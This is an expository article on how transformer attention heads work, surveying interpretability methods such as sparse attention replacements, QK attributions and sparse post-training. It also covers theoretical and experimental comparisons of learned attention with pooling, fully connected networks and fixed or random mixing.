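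A feature that can combine heads is more flexible, so it would probably bring some improvement even without superposition. That flexibility doesn't explain the loss of interpretability as easily. Jermyn and colleagues said the result made them moderately more confident in superposition, and asked readers to treat their work as preliminary. They also found signs that operations span layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the values of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately.

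### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to separate the operations directly. Their method, low-rank sparse attention, replaces an attention layer with one that has far more heads, each able to move only one number. Head $h$ reads a number from each position with a vector $w_v^h$, averages these numbers with its attention weights, and writes the result along one fixed direction $w_o^h$:

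$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(x_j \cdot w_v^h), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

At each position, the layer keeps only the $K$ heads with the largest $z_i^h$. Training minimises the squared difference between its output and the original layer's, on text sampled from 800 million tokens. The individual terms in the first sum show which positions activated the head.

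| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Replacement heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Heads active at each position | 64 | 128 |

The replacement heads share query and key weights in groups, so the 6,000 heads in a Pythia layer have only 96 different attention patterns. He and colleagues could not simplify the queries and keys as they had the values, because performance fell sharply when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads.

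The replacement layers contained narrower versions of many known heads, including successor, copy-suppression and sink heads. One head performed induction only for the word "you", and two of Pythia's original induction heads contributed almost equally to its output. In Llama, three heads fetched the first number in "36+62=". One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4 to 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three conditions.

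To measure how often an operation spans several original heads, He and colleagues counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each replacement head's output in Pythia. The main text of their paper says that about a quarter of the learned units span several heads. The detailed results in its appendix give a higher figure, of about half:

| Original heads needed | Share of replacement heads |
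|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

The figure depends on the threshold, since a unit that gets 89% of its output from one head counts as spanning two. Even so, many operations belong mainly to one head.

Another of their tests suggests that the original attention patterns are still useful units. The replacement left 11.3% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained when it learned its own query and key weights, and 12.4% when it kept the original ones. He and colleagues concluded that the learned weights contain something new, but the gap is small, so much of the benefit may come from splitting up what heads write rather than from new attention patterns.

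An AI model wrote explanations of the replacement heads and then used them to predict when each head would be active. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features, the replacement heads scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the rest. But most replacement heads were inactive, and the method would miss operations that span layers. In a later version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report induction heads that match characters within tokens.

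None of this proves that superposition exists. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) points out that methods of this type don't directly test the superposition hypothesis. A method designed to describe a layer with thousands of sparse units will produce thousands of units whether or not the model works that way.

### Splitting the weights themselves

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits each weight matrix of a 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces, instead of training a different kind of layer. The pieces add up to the original matrix, apart from a small remainder. Each piece responds to one direction in the input and can write to every head in the layer. The training is designed to find pieces such that only a few matter on any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination.

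One head in the second of the model's four layers does at least two jobs, and it shares both with other heads. It puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Much of this attention comes from one query piece interacting with one key piece, and the same pair has this effect in other heads too. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query pieces had little effect. The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which directs attention to phrase boundaries, at short range in some heads and long range in others.

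Other behaviours were concentrated in fewer heads. For example, a query piece for verbs in phrases such as "it is" and "there is" acted mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in another.

This decomposition is incomplete too. With only the important pieces kept, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a range the original model had reached with 8–12% of its training compute. Small circuits made of these pieces can also be misleading. After "The princess lost", six pieces were enough to raise the probability of "her" from 0.59 to 0.90. But when the researchers restored other, supposedly unimportant pieces in the most damaging proportions they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit of 150 pieces held up much better under this test.

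### Breaking an attention score into pairs of features

These methods show what information moves and between which positions, but mostly not why a head prefers one position to another. Kamath and colleagues addressed this with QK attributions, which need no new heads. They first use sparse autoencoders to write each residual vector as a sum of features:

$$x_i = \sum_m a_{im} f_m + r_i$$

Here $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $a_{im}$ is how active it is at position $i$, and $r_i$ contains a constant and whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Putting these sums into a head's score, before scaling, gives one term for every pair of features:

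$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top = \sum_{m,n} a_{im}\, a_{jn}\, \big(f_m W_{QK} f_n^\top\big) + \text{terms containing } r_i \text{ or } r_j$$

One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". Suppose the final "Mary" has two active features, and so does the earlier "Sue". With invented numbers, where each product is the two activations times the head's weight for that pair, the terms might be:

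| Feature at "Mary" (activation) | "follows Mary" at "Sue" (3) | "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.4 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

Almost all of the total score of 4.9 comes from two separate matches, one from ordinary induction and one connecting two names of aunts. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in the real model, with no strong contributions from the mixed pairs. They also found several other kinds of interaction, including a general tendency to attend to names.

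A large model has many heads, so researchers need to know which scores are worth explaining. Head loadings measure how much each head contributes to the influence of one feature on another in the next layer. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(f_s W_{OV}^h f_t^\top\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

A head has a large loading only if it attends to the source and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. If the feature activations are 2 and 1 and the OV term is 0.5, a head with an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 0.8, and one with a weight of 0.05 has a loading of 0.05.

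Kamath and colleagues add both measures to attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a particular prompt. Earlier graphs took attention patterns as given, so they could show that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended there.

### Finding "Sally" and the right answer

In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the important heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts or uncles. An earlier group of heads had moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". The attention scores of these earlier heads came mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" matching features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". They moved information from the previous token, as previous-token heads do, but they seem to have found that token at least partly by its content.

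The researchers then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the key calculations of about 3–10% of the model's heads. Haiku then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same result, so self-repair had been offsetting part of the effect.

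Another prompt asked when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as answers A, B and C. The heads that carried "B" to the end of the prompt attended to positions with a "correct answer" feature. They tended to do this in any context, but more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the feature on answer B and adding it to A or C changed the model's choice as this explanation predicts.

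The explanation goes back only one step and leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The graph showed features for the year and for the end of the war, but reconstruction errors hid the information arriving from other positions.

### Checking a fact without working it out

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it does this in the obvious way, by working out that bananas are yellow and comparing that with the color in the question.

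They found two groups of heads that attend from the color word back to "banana". In concordance heads, features for yellow and banana raise the attention score, while features for red and banana lower it. Discordance heads reverse these effects. Concordance heads then write a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes", and discordance heads write one for discordant statements, which leads to "No". The comparison happens in the QK circuit, so the answer depends largely on which heads attend to "banana".

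In the yellow version, the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads. Concordance heads then attended less to "banana", discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of just one of these heads could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads, possibly because a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct but fail only one to count as wrong.

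The same heads also responded to "18+5=23?". At "23", the model had a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5. This feature matched the "5" in concordance heads, and the signs reversed when the question had a 6 instead. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. But failing to find a computation is weaker evidence than finding one, especially with a method that doesn't fully reconstruct the model's vectors.

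The eigenvalues of the QK matrices were mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads. This supports the labels without relying on the autoencoder's features. But Kamath and colleagues named the heads for their behavior on these prompts and did not expect them to have only one role elsewhere.

### What the attributions leave unexplained

QK attributions explain the score at each position, but not how positions compete in the softmax. Researchers can also break down the scores of competing positions, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find which ones matter.

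Their published cases cover only a few prompts in one model, and they left the effects of position in the "Sally" example for later work. Because they split the network at every layer, their estimates of influences passing through MLPs are approximations that may hold only for the prompt in question.

Perhaps no short list of simple matches explains most attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce patterns with features that each compare one direction in the query with one in the key, but they could not do this well with a reasonably small number of active features. Roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the accuracy they achieved, and adding more didn't improve it. This fits the difficulty He and colleagues had reducing the dimensions of queries and keys.

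The low-rank sparse attention team combined its method with transcoders, which imitate MLPs using interpretable features, to replace both the attention and the MLP in every layer. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* dates these complete replacement models to February 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs for one of them, based on Qwen3-1.7B, that list the feature pairs contributing to each small head's attention.

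### Training models to use fewer connections

Researchers can also change the model so that its attention is easier to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate $G_{ij}$ to every attention weight in models that had already been trained:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P(G_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

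A gate is either 0 or 1, so it can remove a connection completely, which softmax can't do. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss close to a target.

| | GPT-2 (124M) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The models therefore needed very few connections, at least on sequences of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. Part of the reduction may come from removing connections to attention sinks. The gates act after the softmax, so a gate can remove a connection to a sink even when the head still puts weight on it.

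The circuits also became smaller. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter in a copying task. Across their tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Because connections fell much more than heads, the extra training seems to have mainly simplified what happens within and between heads.

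Draye and colleagues also examined the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the influence of "large" on the prediction "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. They describe this as agreeing with an antonym case that Kamath and colleagues had studied in French. The match is loose, because "opposite" features acted mainly through the keys in GPT-2, whereas Kamath and colleagues had suppressed them in the queries in Haiku. This made Haiku offer synonyms of "petit" (small) instead of its normal answer, "grand" (big).

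Another approach, weight-sparse training, limits the number of nonzero weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it makes circuits much smaller and neurons more likely to have a single meaning, but its main drawbacks are that training is unstable and hard to scale up.

A circuit found in a sparse model explains that model, but the original model may have reached the same answer by a different method. Sparse training also does not give each behaviour its own head, since even a simple copying task still used nine heads.

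## What can attention compute more cheaply than fixed pooling or a fully connected network?

Attention heads in trained models copy names, retrieve passages and continue sequences, but fixed pooling or a fully connected network might do these jobs too. Theorists have compared the architectures on artificial tasks, where they can prove how large each network must be or how many training examples it needs.

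Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, introduced a task called sparse averaging, in which the input itself names which $q$ of $N$ items to average. (Here $q$ is a number, not a query.) Each position $i$ holds a data vector $z_i$ and a request $y_i$, which is a set of $q$ positions. The correct output at position $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{q} \sum_{j \in y_i} z_j$$

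Suppose the items are 1, 5, 3 and 7, and each request is for the average of two of them. The average of the second and fourth is 6, and the average of the first and third is 2. A plain average of all four items returns 4 for both requests. Any other fixed weights also return the same number for both, so the result is off by at least 2 for at least one request.

### How attention finds the requested items

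An attention head can solve the task if the keys represent positions, the queries represent requests and the values are the items. In the simplest version, each position has its own coordinate. The key for position 2 has a 1 in coordinate 2 and zeros elsewhere, and the query for "second and fourth" has the number $c$ in coordinates 2 and 4. Requested positions then score $c$ and the others score 0, so each requested position gets the weight

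$$\frac{1}{q + (N-q)\,e^{-c}}$$

With $c = 5$, the head gives each requested item a weight of 0.497. It outputs 5.97 for the first request and 2.03 for the second, and a larger $c$ brings both closer to the right answers.

Sanford and colleagues shorten these keys from $N$ entries to roughly $q \log N$ by using random vectors of positive and negative signs, which are nearly at right angles to one another. For every request, there is a query whose dot product is exactly 1 with each requested key and at most ½ with every other key. Multiplying this query by a large enough number puts almost all the attention weight on the requested items. With 1,000 items and an error tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives a multiplier of 22. Each unrequested item then gets at most about 1/60,000 of the weight of a requested one, so all the unrequested items together get less than 2% of the weight of a single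 requested item.

If each data vector has $d$ entries, the head needs a width of order $d + q \log N$. The width must grow with $q$. There are $2^q$ possible requests that choose one position from each of $q$ pairs. For any two of these requests, some list of items gives different answers, so the head's vectors at the requesting position must also differ. Those vectors therefore have to hold at least $q$ bits.

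The width doesn't include the computation needed to turn a request into a query. Sanford and colleagues let the MLP before the head be any function, even a lookup table with one entry for each of the 166 million ways to choose three items from 1,000. In practice, a model could approximate the query well by adding the keys of the requested positions, as long as those keys are close enough to orthogonal.

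### Why a fully connected network needs a wide first layer

A fully connected network takes all the items as one long vector $x$, and its first layer computes weighted sums of the entries, $Wx$. Suppose there are four items but the first layer computes only three sums: first plus second, second plus third, and third plus fourth. The lists 1, 5, 3, 7 and 2, 4, 4, 6 both give the sums 6, 8 and 10, so the later layers receive the same input for both. If the task is to average the second and fourth items, the network gives the same output for both lists, although the correct averages are 6 and 5.

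Other choices of three sums have the same problem with other lists. If $W$ has fewer rows than there are numbers in the data, some nonzero $u$ satisfies $Wu = 0$, so the network gives the same answer to any request whether the data is $u$ or $-u$. Sanford and colleagues scale $u$ so that its largest item has length 1, then request that item together with $q-1$ items that are zero. The two right answers have length $1/q$ and point in opposite directions, so the network is wrong by at least $1/q$ on one of them. They conclude that when $q \le N/2$, a network needs a first layer of width at least $Nd/2$ to keep every error below $1/(2q)$. Adding layers or changing the activation functions doesn't help, because the first layer has already lost the information.

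Recurrent networks have a similar problem when the requests come after the items, because they must store information about the items before receiving the requests that determine which ones are needed. Sanford and colleagues prove that such a network needs at least $(N-1)/2$ bits of memory, even when each request is for one item.

A transformer still stores the whole list, because it keeps a vector at every position. But it needs fewer learned weights than the fully connected network, because every position uses the same matrices, whose width grows only with the logarithm of $N$. In the fully connected network, the number of weights in the first layer alone grows with $N^2$. Attention's running time also grows with $N^2$. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) proves that, under a standard conjecture, computing $L$ layers of $H$ heads with short vectors requires nearly $LHN^2$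 steps.

### What pooling can and can't do

A more capable form of fixed pooling passes each item through a network, adds up the results, and passes the sum to a second network. This can solve sparse averaging if the pooled vector has a separate slot for every item, because the second network then receives the whole list and can average whichever items are requested.

If the first network processes the $N$ items without the request, a pooled vector of fewer than $N$ numbers isn't enough to answer every request correctly. When each item is a single number between −1 and 1, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology implies that any continuous way of compressing the $N$ numbers into fewer gives the same result for some list and its negative, where at least one item is 1 in one list and −1 in the other. The second network then receives the same pooled vector for both lists, so it can't return the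 correct value of that item for both.

Sved, Nambiar and Siegel (2026) used the same theorem to prove a more general bound in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling*. A pooling network can approximate every continuous function of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions that ignores their order only if its pooled vector has at least $d(n-1)$ entries. Earlier work had shown that $2nd+1$ are enough. For 1,000 points in four dimensions, the minimum is therefore between 3,996 and 8,001. Restrictions on the networks can increase the size required. *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks* (2022) considers networks with analytic activation functions. It constructs a function that needs exponential width with this kind of pooling, but that an architecture comparing pairs of items can approximate efficiently.

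Pooling does much better if the request is attached to every item. The first network can then set unrequested items to zero, and a plain sum gives the answer. But if 1,000 positions have different requests, the model has to process and sum the items again for each one, whereas an attention head uses the same keys and values for all of them.

Averaging can also hide a weak signal. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies a yes-or-no task in which every token contains random noise and a few tokens in each positive example also contain a fixed signal vector. Suppose one token in 10,000 contains a signal of strength 10. Along the signal's direction, averaging reduces the signal to 0.001 and the noise to a typical size of 0.01, so the noise is larger than the signal. A softmax that scores tokens along this direction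 gives the right token a score of about 10, while the highest score among the others is typically about 4.

For sequences of length $L$, Barnfield and colleagues show that the signal must grow like $\sqrt{L}$ for a linear classifier, whether it takes the average of the tokens or the whole input as one vector, but only like $\log L$ for attention. Their attention model uses one learned query for all inputs, so it is the content-weighted pooling that Raffel and Ellis had used, and the result doesn't depend on queries that change with context. The linear classifiers are also weak baselines, because a pooling model that set small values in each token to zero before averaging would avoid much of the signal's dilution.

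### Does training find the solution?

Training may not find a small network that solves a task, even if one exists. Sanford and colleagues trained an attention model, a fully connected network with 256 hidden units, and a recurrent network on 1,000 examples of sparse averaging, with 20 items and three requested at a time. Only the attention model did well on new examples.

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can find the attention solution. Each input contains random items and one random request. The one-layer model starts with all its weights at zero, so at first it attends equally to every position. When each position has its own coordinate, training changes only two numbers, the scale of the values and the sharpness $C$ of the match between request and position. The scale settles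 at 1, while $C$ keeps growing. With 200 items and three requested, each requested item gets 0.5% of the attention at $C = 0$, 23.1% at $C = 5$ and 33.2% at $C = 10$, close to the ideal of one third.

A similar theorem covers shorter, random position codes, which reduce the width to order $d + q \log N$. Drawing new codes throughout training also helps with longer inputs. In an experiment, models trained on inputs of 200 items and tested on inputs of 250 to 400 reached almost zero error with changing codes, but not with fixed ones.

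For fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues show that any first layer narrower than $Nd$ leaves an average squared error of at least

$$\frac{N-q}{Nq(N-1)}$$

This improves on the earlier bound, which concerned only the worst inputs, but the minimum error it guarantees is tiny. For 200 five-dimensional items, three of them requested, that minimum is 0.00165. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.67, so the bound rules out a perfect solution but allows one that removes 99.9% of that error. A much narrower network probably does worse than the bound, but the theorem doesn't establish by how much.

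The training result assumes that each step uses the exact average loss over all possible inputs, so it doesn't show how many examples a model needs. The researchers also supplied the codes for positions and requests, which a real model would have to learn.

### How many examples does each architecture need?

Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, counted examples instead of measuring width. In their version of the task, the output at each position can be any suitable function $g$ of the $q$ requested items, not only their average. They prove that a one-layer transformer with $q$ heads needs a number of examples that depends on $N$ only through logarithms. The proof assumes that:

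- extreme items and outputs are rare
- a two-layer network can approximate $g$ well
- each token comes with codes for its own position and the positions it requests, and different codes are far enough apart
- training finds the weights that fit the examples best, within a limit on their size.

The comparison with other architectures depends on whether all positions make the same request:

| Architecture | Same request at every position | Different requests |
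|---|---|---|
| Transformer with $q$ heads | almost independent of $N$ | almost independent of $N$ |
| Recurrent network | almost independent of $N$ | at least $N^c$ examples, for some $c > 0$ |
| Fully connected network | at least about $Nd$ examples | at least about $Nd$ examples |

The fully connected network does badly even when the output is a simple linear function of one requested item. If always answering zero has an error of 1, then after $n$ examples its error is still at least

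$$1 - \frac{n}{Nd}$$

A fully connected network trained on 5,000 examples, each containing 1,000 items of 10 dimensions, has an error of at least 0.5, however wide it is. This bound applies to training methods that penalise large weights, which make every row of the first layer a combination of the training inputs. Those 5,000 inputs span at most 5,000 of the 10,000 input dimensions, and the network's output doesn't depend on any part of an input outside that span. A transformer avoids this limit because it applies the same weights at every position.

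In the proof, the recurrent network can handle a shared request by processing each item separately and keeping a running total. This is fixed pooling with the request attached to each item, so attention's advantage over pooling on this task comes from handling different requests at different positions.

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) shows that the number of examples transformers need must, in general, grow at least with the logarithm of the context length, so the remaining logarithmic growth isn't just a weakness of the proof.

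### Why one task needs one head and the other needs several

One head can solve sparse averaging for any number of requested items, because the answer is itself a weighted average. If the task is instead to add the squares of two requested numbers, the answer is 74 for 5 and 7, and 80 for 4 and 8. But a head that averages the two numbers outputs 6 in both cases. Two heads can each retrieve one of the numbers, and the MLP after them can then compute the squares.

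Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove a bound for a similar task, in which the output depends on the squared lengths of $q$ requested vectors. With $H$ heads, the error is at least

$$1 - \frac{(q+d)H}{qd}$$

For $q = 10$ and $d = 100$, one head leaves an error of at least 0.89, and five heads leave at least 0.45. This lower bound reaches zero only at about nine heads. The paper also proves that the model needs at least $q$ heads, but only with extra restrictions on the query and key matrices.

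The result assumes that the heads come before the MLP. If an earlier MLP had already computed the square of each number, one head could average the squares. A deeper transformer can do this, so the bound doesn't mean that it needs a separate head for every item it combines. It does need separate heads when $g$ depends on the items in a way that no average of separately processed items can capture within the head's width.

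### What is possible and what is practical

Kratsios and Furuya (2025) prove in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* that fully connected networks (MLPs), like transformers, can in principle approximate any continuous function of a query and a context that doesn't depend on the order of the context. Their proof divides the possible contexts into small regions and builds a network that gives a nearly constant output in each one.

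The proof uses a very large MLP, whose depth and width bounds contain the factor $N^{2C}$, where $N$ is the number of distinct tokens and $C$ is the context length. In Kratsios and Furuya's example, a seven-token sentence with six distinct tokens, this factor is already about 78 billion. These are only upper bounds, so a much smaller MLP might work. Kratsios and Furuya also get their transformer bounds by converting the MLP into a transformer of the same depth and width, so the proof doesn't show that a transformer can be smaller. It does rule out the explanation that transformers succeed because only they can represent such functions, so their advantage must come from size, data or training.

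### Relations among three items

Attention scores compare two positions at a time, which suits some tasks better than others. Sanford and colleagues consider a list of whole numbers in which each position has to report whether its number and another one add up to a multiple of $M$. One head can do this with queries and keys of three entries. It places the numbers on a circle so that the score between $x_i$ and $x_j$ is proportional to

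$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (x_i + x_j)}{M}\right)$$

which is largest exactly when the sum is a multiple of $M$. An extra blank token acts as a sink when there is no match.

The task becomes much harder when three numbers must add up to a multiple of $M$. In a list of 1,000, each number has almost 500,000 possible pairs of partners, but a head's score for one partner can't depend on the other. Sanford and colleagues prove that for a single layer to solve the task, the product of its number of heads, their width and its numerical precision must grow almost in proportion to the list's length $N$. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) also proves that one layer of standard attention can't solve the task if its size grows more slowly than every power of $N$.

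Small training experiments support this. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) trained models with about 1,000 parameters to detect whether any three of 16 numbers sum to a multiple of 64. With more data and layers, standard attention fell behind two methods designed for three-way relations, whose computation grows with the cube of the input length.

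Sanford and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that deeper transformers can't solve the general task efficiently either. Two layers are enough if two of the three numbers are always next to each other, because the first layer can add neighbours and the second can look for a matching pair. Related words are often close together or carry other clues, so language may rarely require the hard version. For example, a model can link a subject, verb and object by joining two of them first.

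Long chains of lookups also take a lot of computation. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) describes a proof by Chen, Peng and Wu that a causal transformer with a fixed number of layers $L$ needs width that grows as a power of the input length to apply $L$ functions one after another.

### The cost of reading only a few tokens

Many recent open-weight models use sparse attention, in which each position scores all visible tokens but attends only to the $k$ with the highest scores, for example 2,048 out of 128,000. This suits tasks like sparse averaging, where only a few items matter. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that one layer of sparse attention is weaker than full attention on tasks that need equal weight on all tokens, where attention acts as a plain average.

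Ding proves a limit for several layers, using a task that combines counting with a lookup. The input contains a table of $N$ random bits and several blocks of random bits. Each block supplies one binary digit of an address, which is 1 if the block has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The output is the table entry at that address. If the table is 0, 1, 1, 0 and the blocks are 10 and 11, the address is 10 in binary, so the output is the third entry, 1.

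Two layers of full attention can always solve this task. The first counts the ones in each block, and the second looks up the entry. With two layers of sparse attention, accuracy on random inputs stays close to 50% for large $N$, even if each position reads $N^{0.9}$ tokens. This assumes that each layer makes only a few separate selections and each position stores little information. The sparse model can reach every token in two steps, but it can't finish computing the address before the last layer, and the few vectors that layer reads can't hold the whole table.

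Adding layers quickly removes the limit. Ding shows that sparse attention can solve the task exactly when $k^{L-1} \ge N$, if each layer can apply any function to what it reads. With $k = 2{,}048$ and a table of about a million bits, three layers are enough, and large language models have many more. The theorem therefore gives little support to Ding's suggestion that sparse attention may help explain why open-weight models have fallen further behind closed ones. Ding acknowledges that computing power and training methods also contribute to the gap.

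## What is lost when learned attention is replaced by fixed mixing?

The theorems about artificial tasks show that fixed mixing can require a much larger network, but they don't show how much a language model would lose without learned attention. A fairer test is to train a model without learned attention from the start, so that its other parts can adapt. Ablating heads in a finished model doesn't measure the loss, because the rest of the model has already learned to rely on them.

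### Freezing one part at a time

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared four versions of the Llama architecture:

- **Standard:** every weight trains.
- **Frozen-QK:** the query and key matrices keep their random starting values, and everything else trains.
- **Frozen-MLP:** the MLPs keep their random starting values, and everything else trains.
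- **MixiT (Mixing Transformer):** the attention weights themselves are random numbers, fixed before training and the same for every input.

A MixiT head computes

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad M = I + R - \bar{R}$$

where $R$ holds small random numbers and $\bar{R}$ subtracts their average, so that each position's weights sum to one. Each position mostly keeps its own value and adds a random mixture of the others. The table shows the main results. Lower is better in the last two rows.

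| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Chains of lookups | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.6% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Bracket matching | 95.8% | – | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | – | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Log perplexity, Wikitext | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Log perplexity, Fineweb-edu | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |

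In the retrieval task, the prompt lists up to 30 key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model has to give the matching value. Picking a listed value at random would be right about 13% of the time, so MixiT did no better than guessing. The chains repeat an induction step several times. For example, in "adcada", the previous "a" was followed by "d" and the previous "d" by "c", so the answer after two steps is "c".

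MixiT does well where the model doesn't need to search. In ten-digit addition, each digit is always in the same place, so fixed weights can bring matching digits together. Whether a review is positive depends mostly on its words taken together. Random weights still mix tokens inefficiently, so MixiT needs many heads to give the MLPs enough different mixtures. With 16 heads it got only 34.7% of additions right, and the best version used 64 heads.

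On Wikitext, the typical probability of the correct token was about 25% lower with frozen queries and keys than in the standard model, and 61% lower with MixiT. On Fineweb-edu, the reductions were about 10% and 64%. The language models were small and processed only 256 tokens at a time, so these results provide little evidence about long texts.

### Why frozen queries and keys can still select

Frozen-QK and MixiT both have random attention, but only MixiT ignores the input. In Frozen-QK, only $W_{QK}$ is frozen. The attention scores still depend on the vectors at the two positions, and training can change how those vectors represent the text. For example, take a frozen matrix and a token A with these values:

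$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_A = (1, 0)$$

A scores 0 with itself, so this head can't match A with an earlier A directly. But A scores 1 with the vector (0, 1), and the rest of the model learns to suit the random matrix. In an induction circuit, for example, the earlier head's OV circuit isn't frozen, so it can learn to write (0, 1) as the "preceded by A" information that A has to match.

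Dong and colleagues saw this kind of circuit in a trained Frozen-QK model. One first-layer head attended to the previous token, and a second-layer head then retrieved the right value. As the number of pairs grew, the Frozen-QK model's accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's, so learning the queries and keys does help.

They also prove that one layer with frozen queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier positions. The theorem sets no limit on the number of heads, so it doesn't explain why small models do well. They argue that MixiT can't do the same because its mixing is linear in the input, but they overlook the MLPs. Enough different random mixtures can preserve the whole context, and a large enough MLP could in principle compute the answer from them. MixiT's failure at retrieval is better evidence about what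 models of practical size learn.

### Which parts store facts?

To measure memory, Dong and colleagues trained small two-layer models on 262,144 random pairs, each worth 9 bits:

| Model | Pairs recalled | Trainable weights | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

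Freezing the MLPs lowered recall the most, even per trainable weight, which fits the evidence that MLPs store much of a model's knowledge. Freezing the queries and keys removed only 8% of the trainable weights but lowered recall by 31 percentage points. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and MLPs work together to store facts.

The exact capacities are less certain. The standard model recalled every pair, so it might be able to store more than 2.98 bits per weight. Every model trained for the same 10,000 steps, so part of the difference may come from how fast they learn. With more weights, Frozen-QK and MixiT also recalled every pair.

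### Fixed patterns in a larger model

MixiT's weights are random, so a model that learned its fixed weights might do better. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, tested this using models with 500 million parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens. Some versions learn query and key matrices but apply them to the same stored passage, or to the same random vectors, for every input, so the learned attention patterns never change with the text. Another version has no mixing between positions. They tried each method in all layers and in alternate layers, with standard attention in the rest.

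| Attention | Wikitext perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.1 | 22.9% | 51.9% |
| Patterns from a stored passage, every layer | 79.1 | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| Patterns from random vectors, every layer | 84.8 | 1.3% | 48.0% |
| No mixing, every layer | 993.5 | 0% | 40.0% |
| Patterns from a stored passage, alternate layers | 38.5 | 20.3% | 52.6% |
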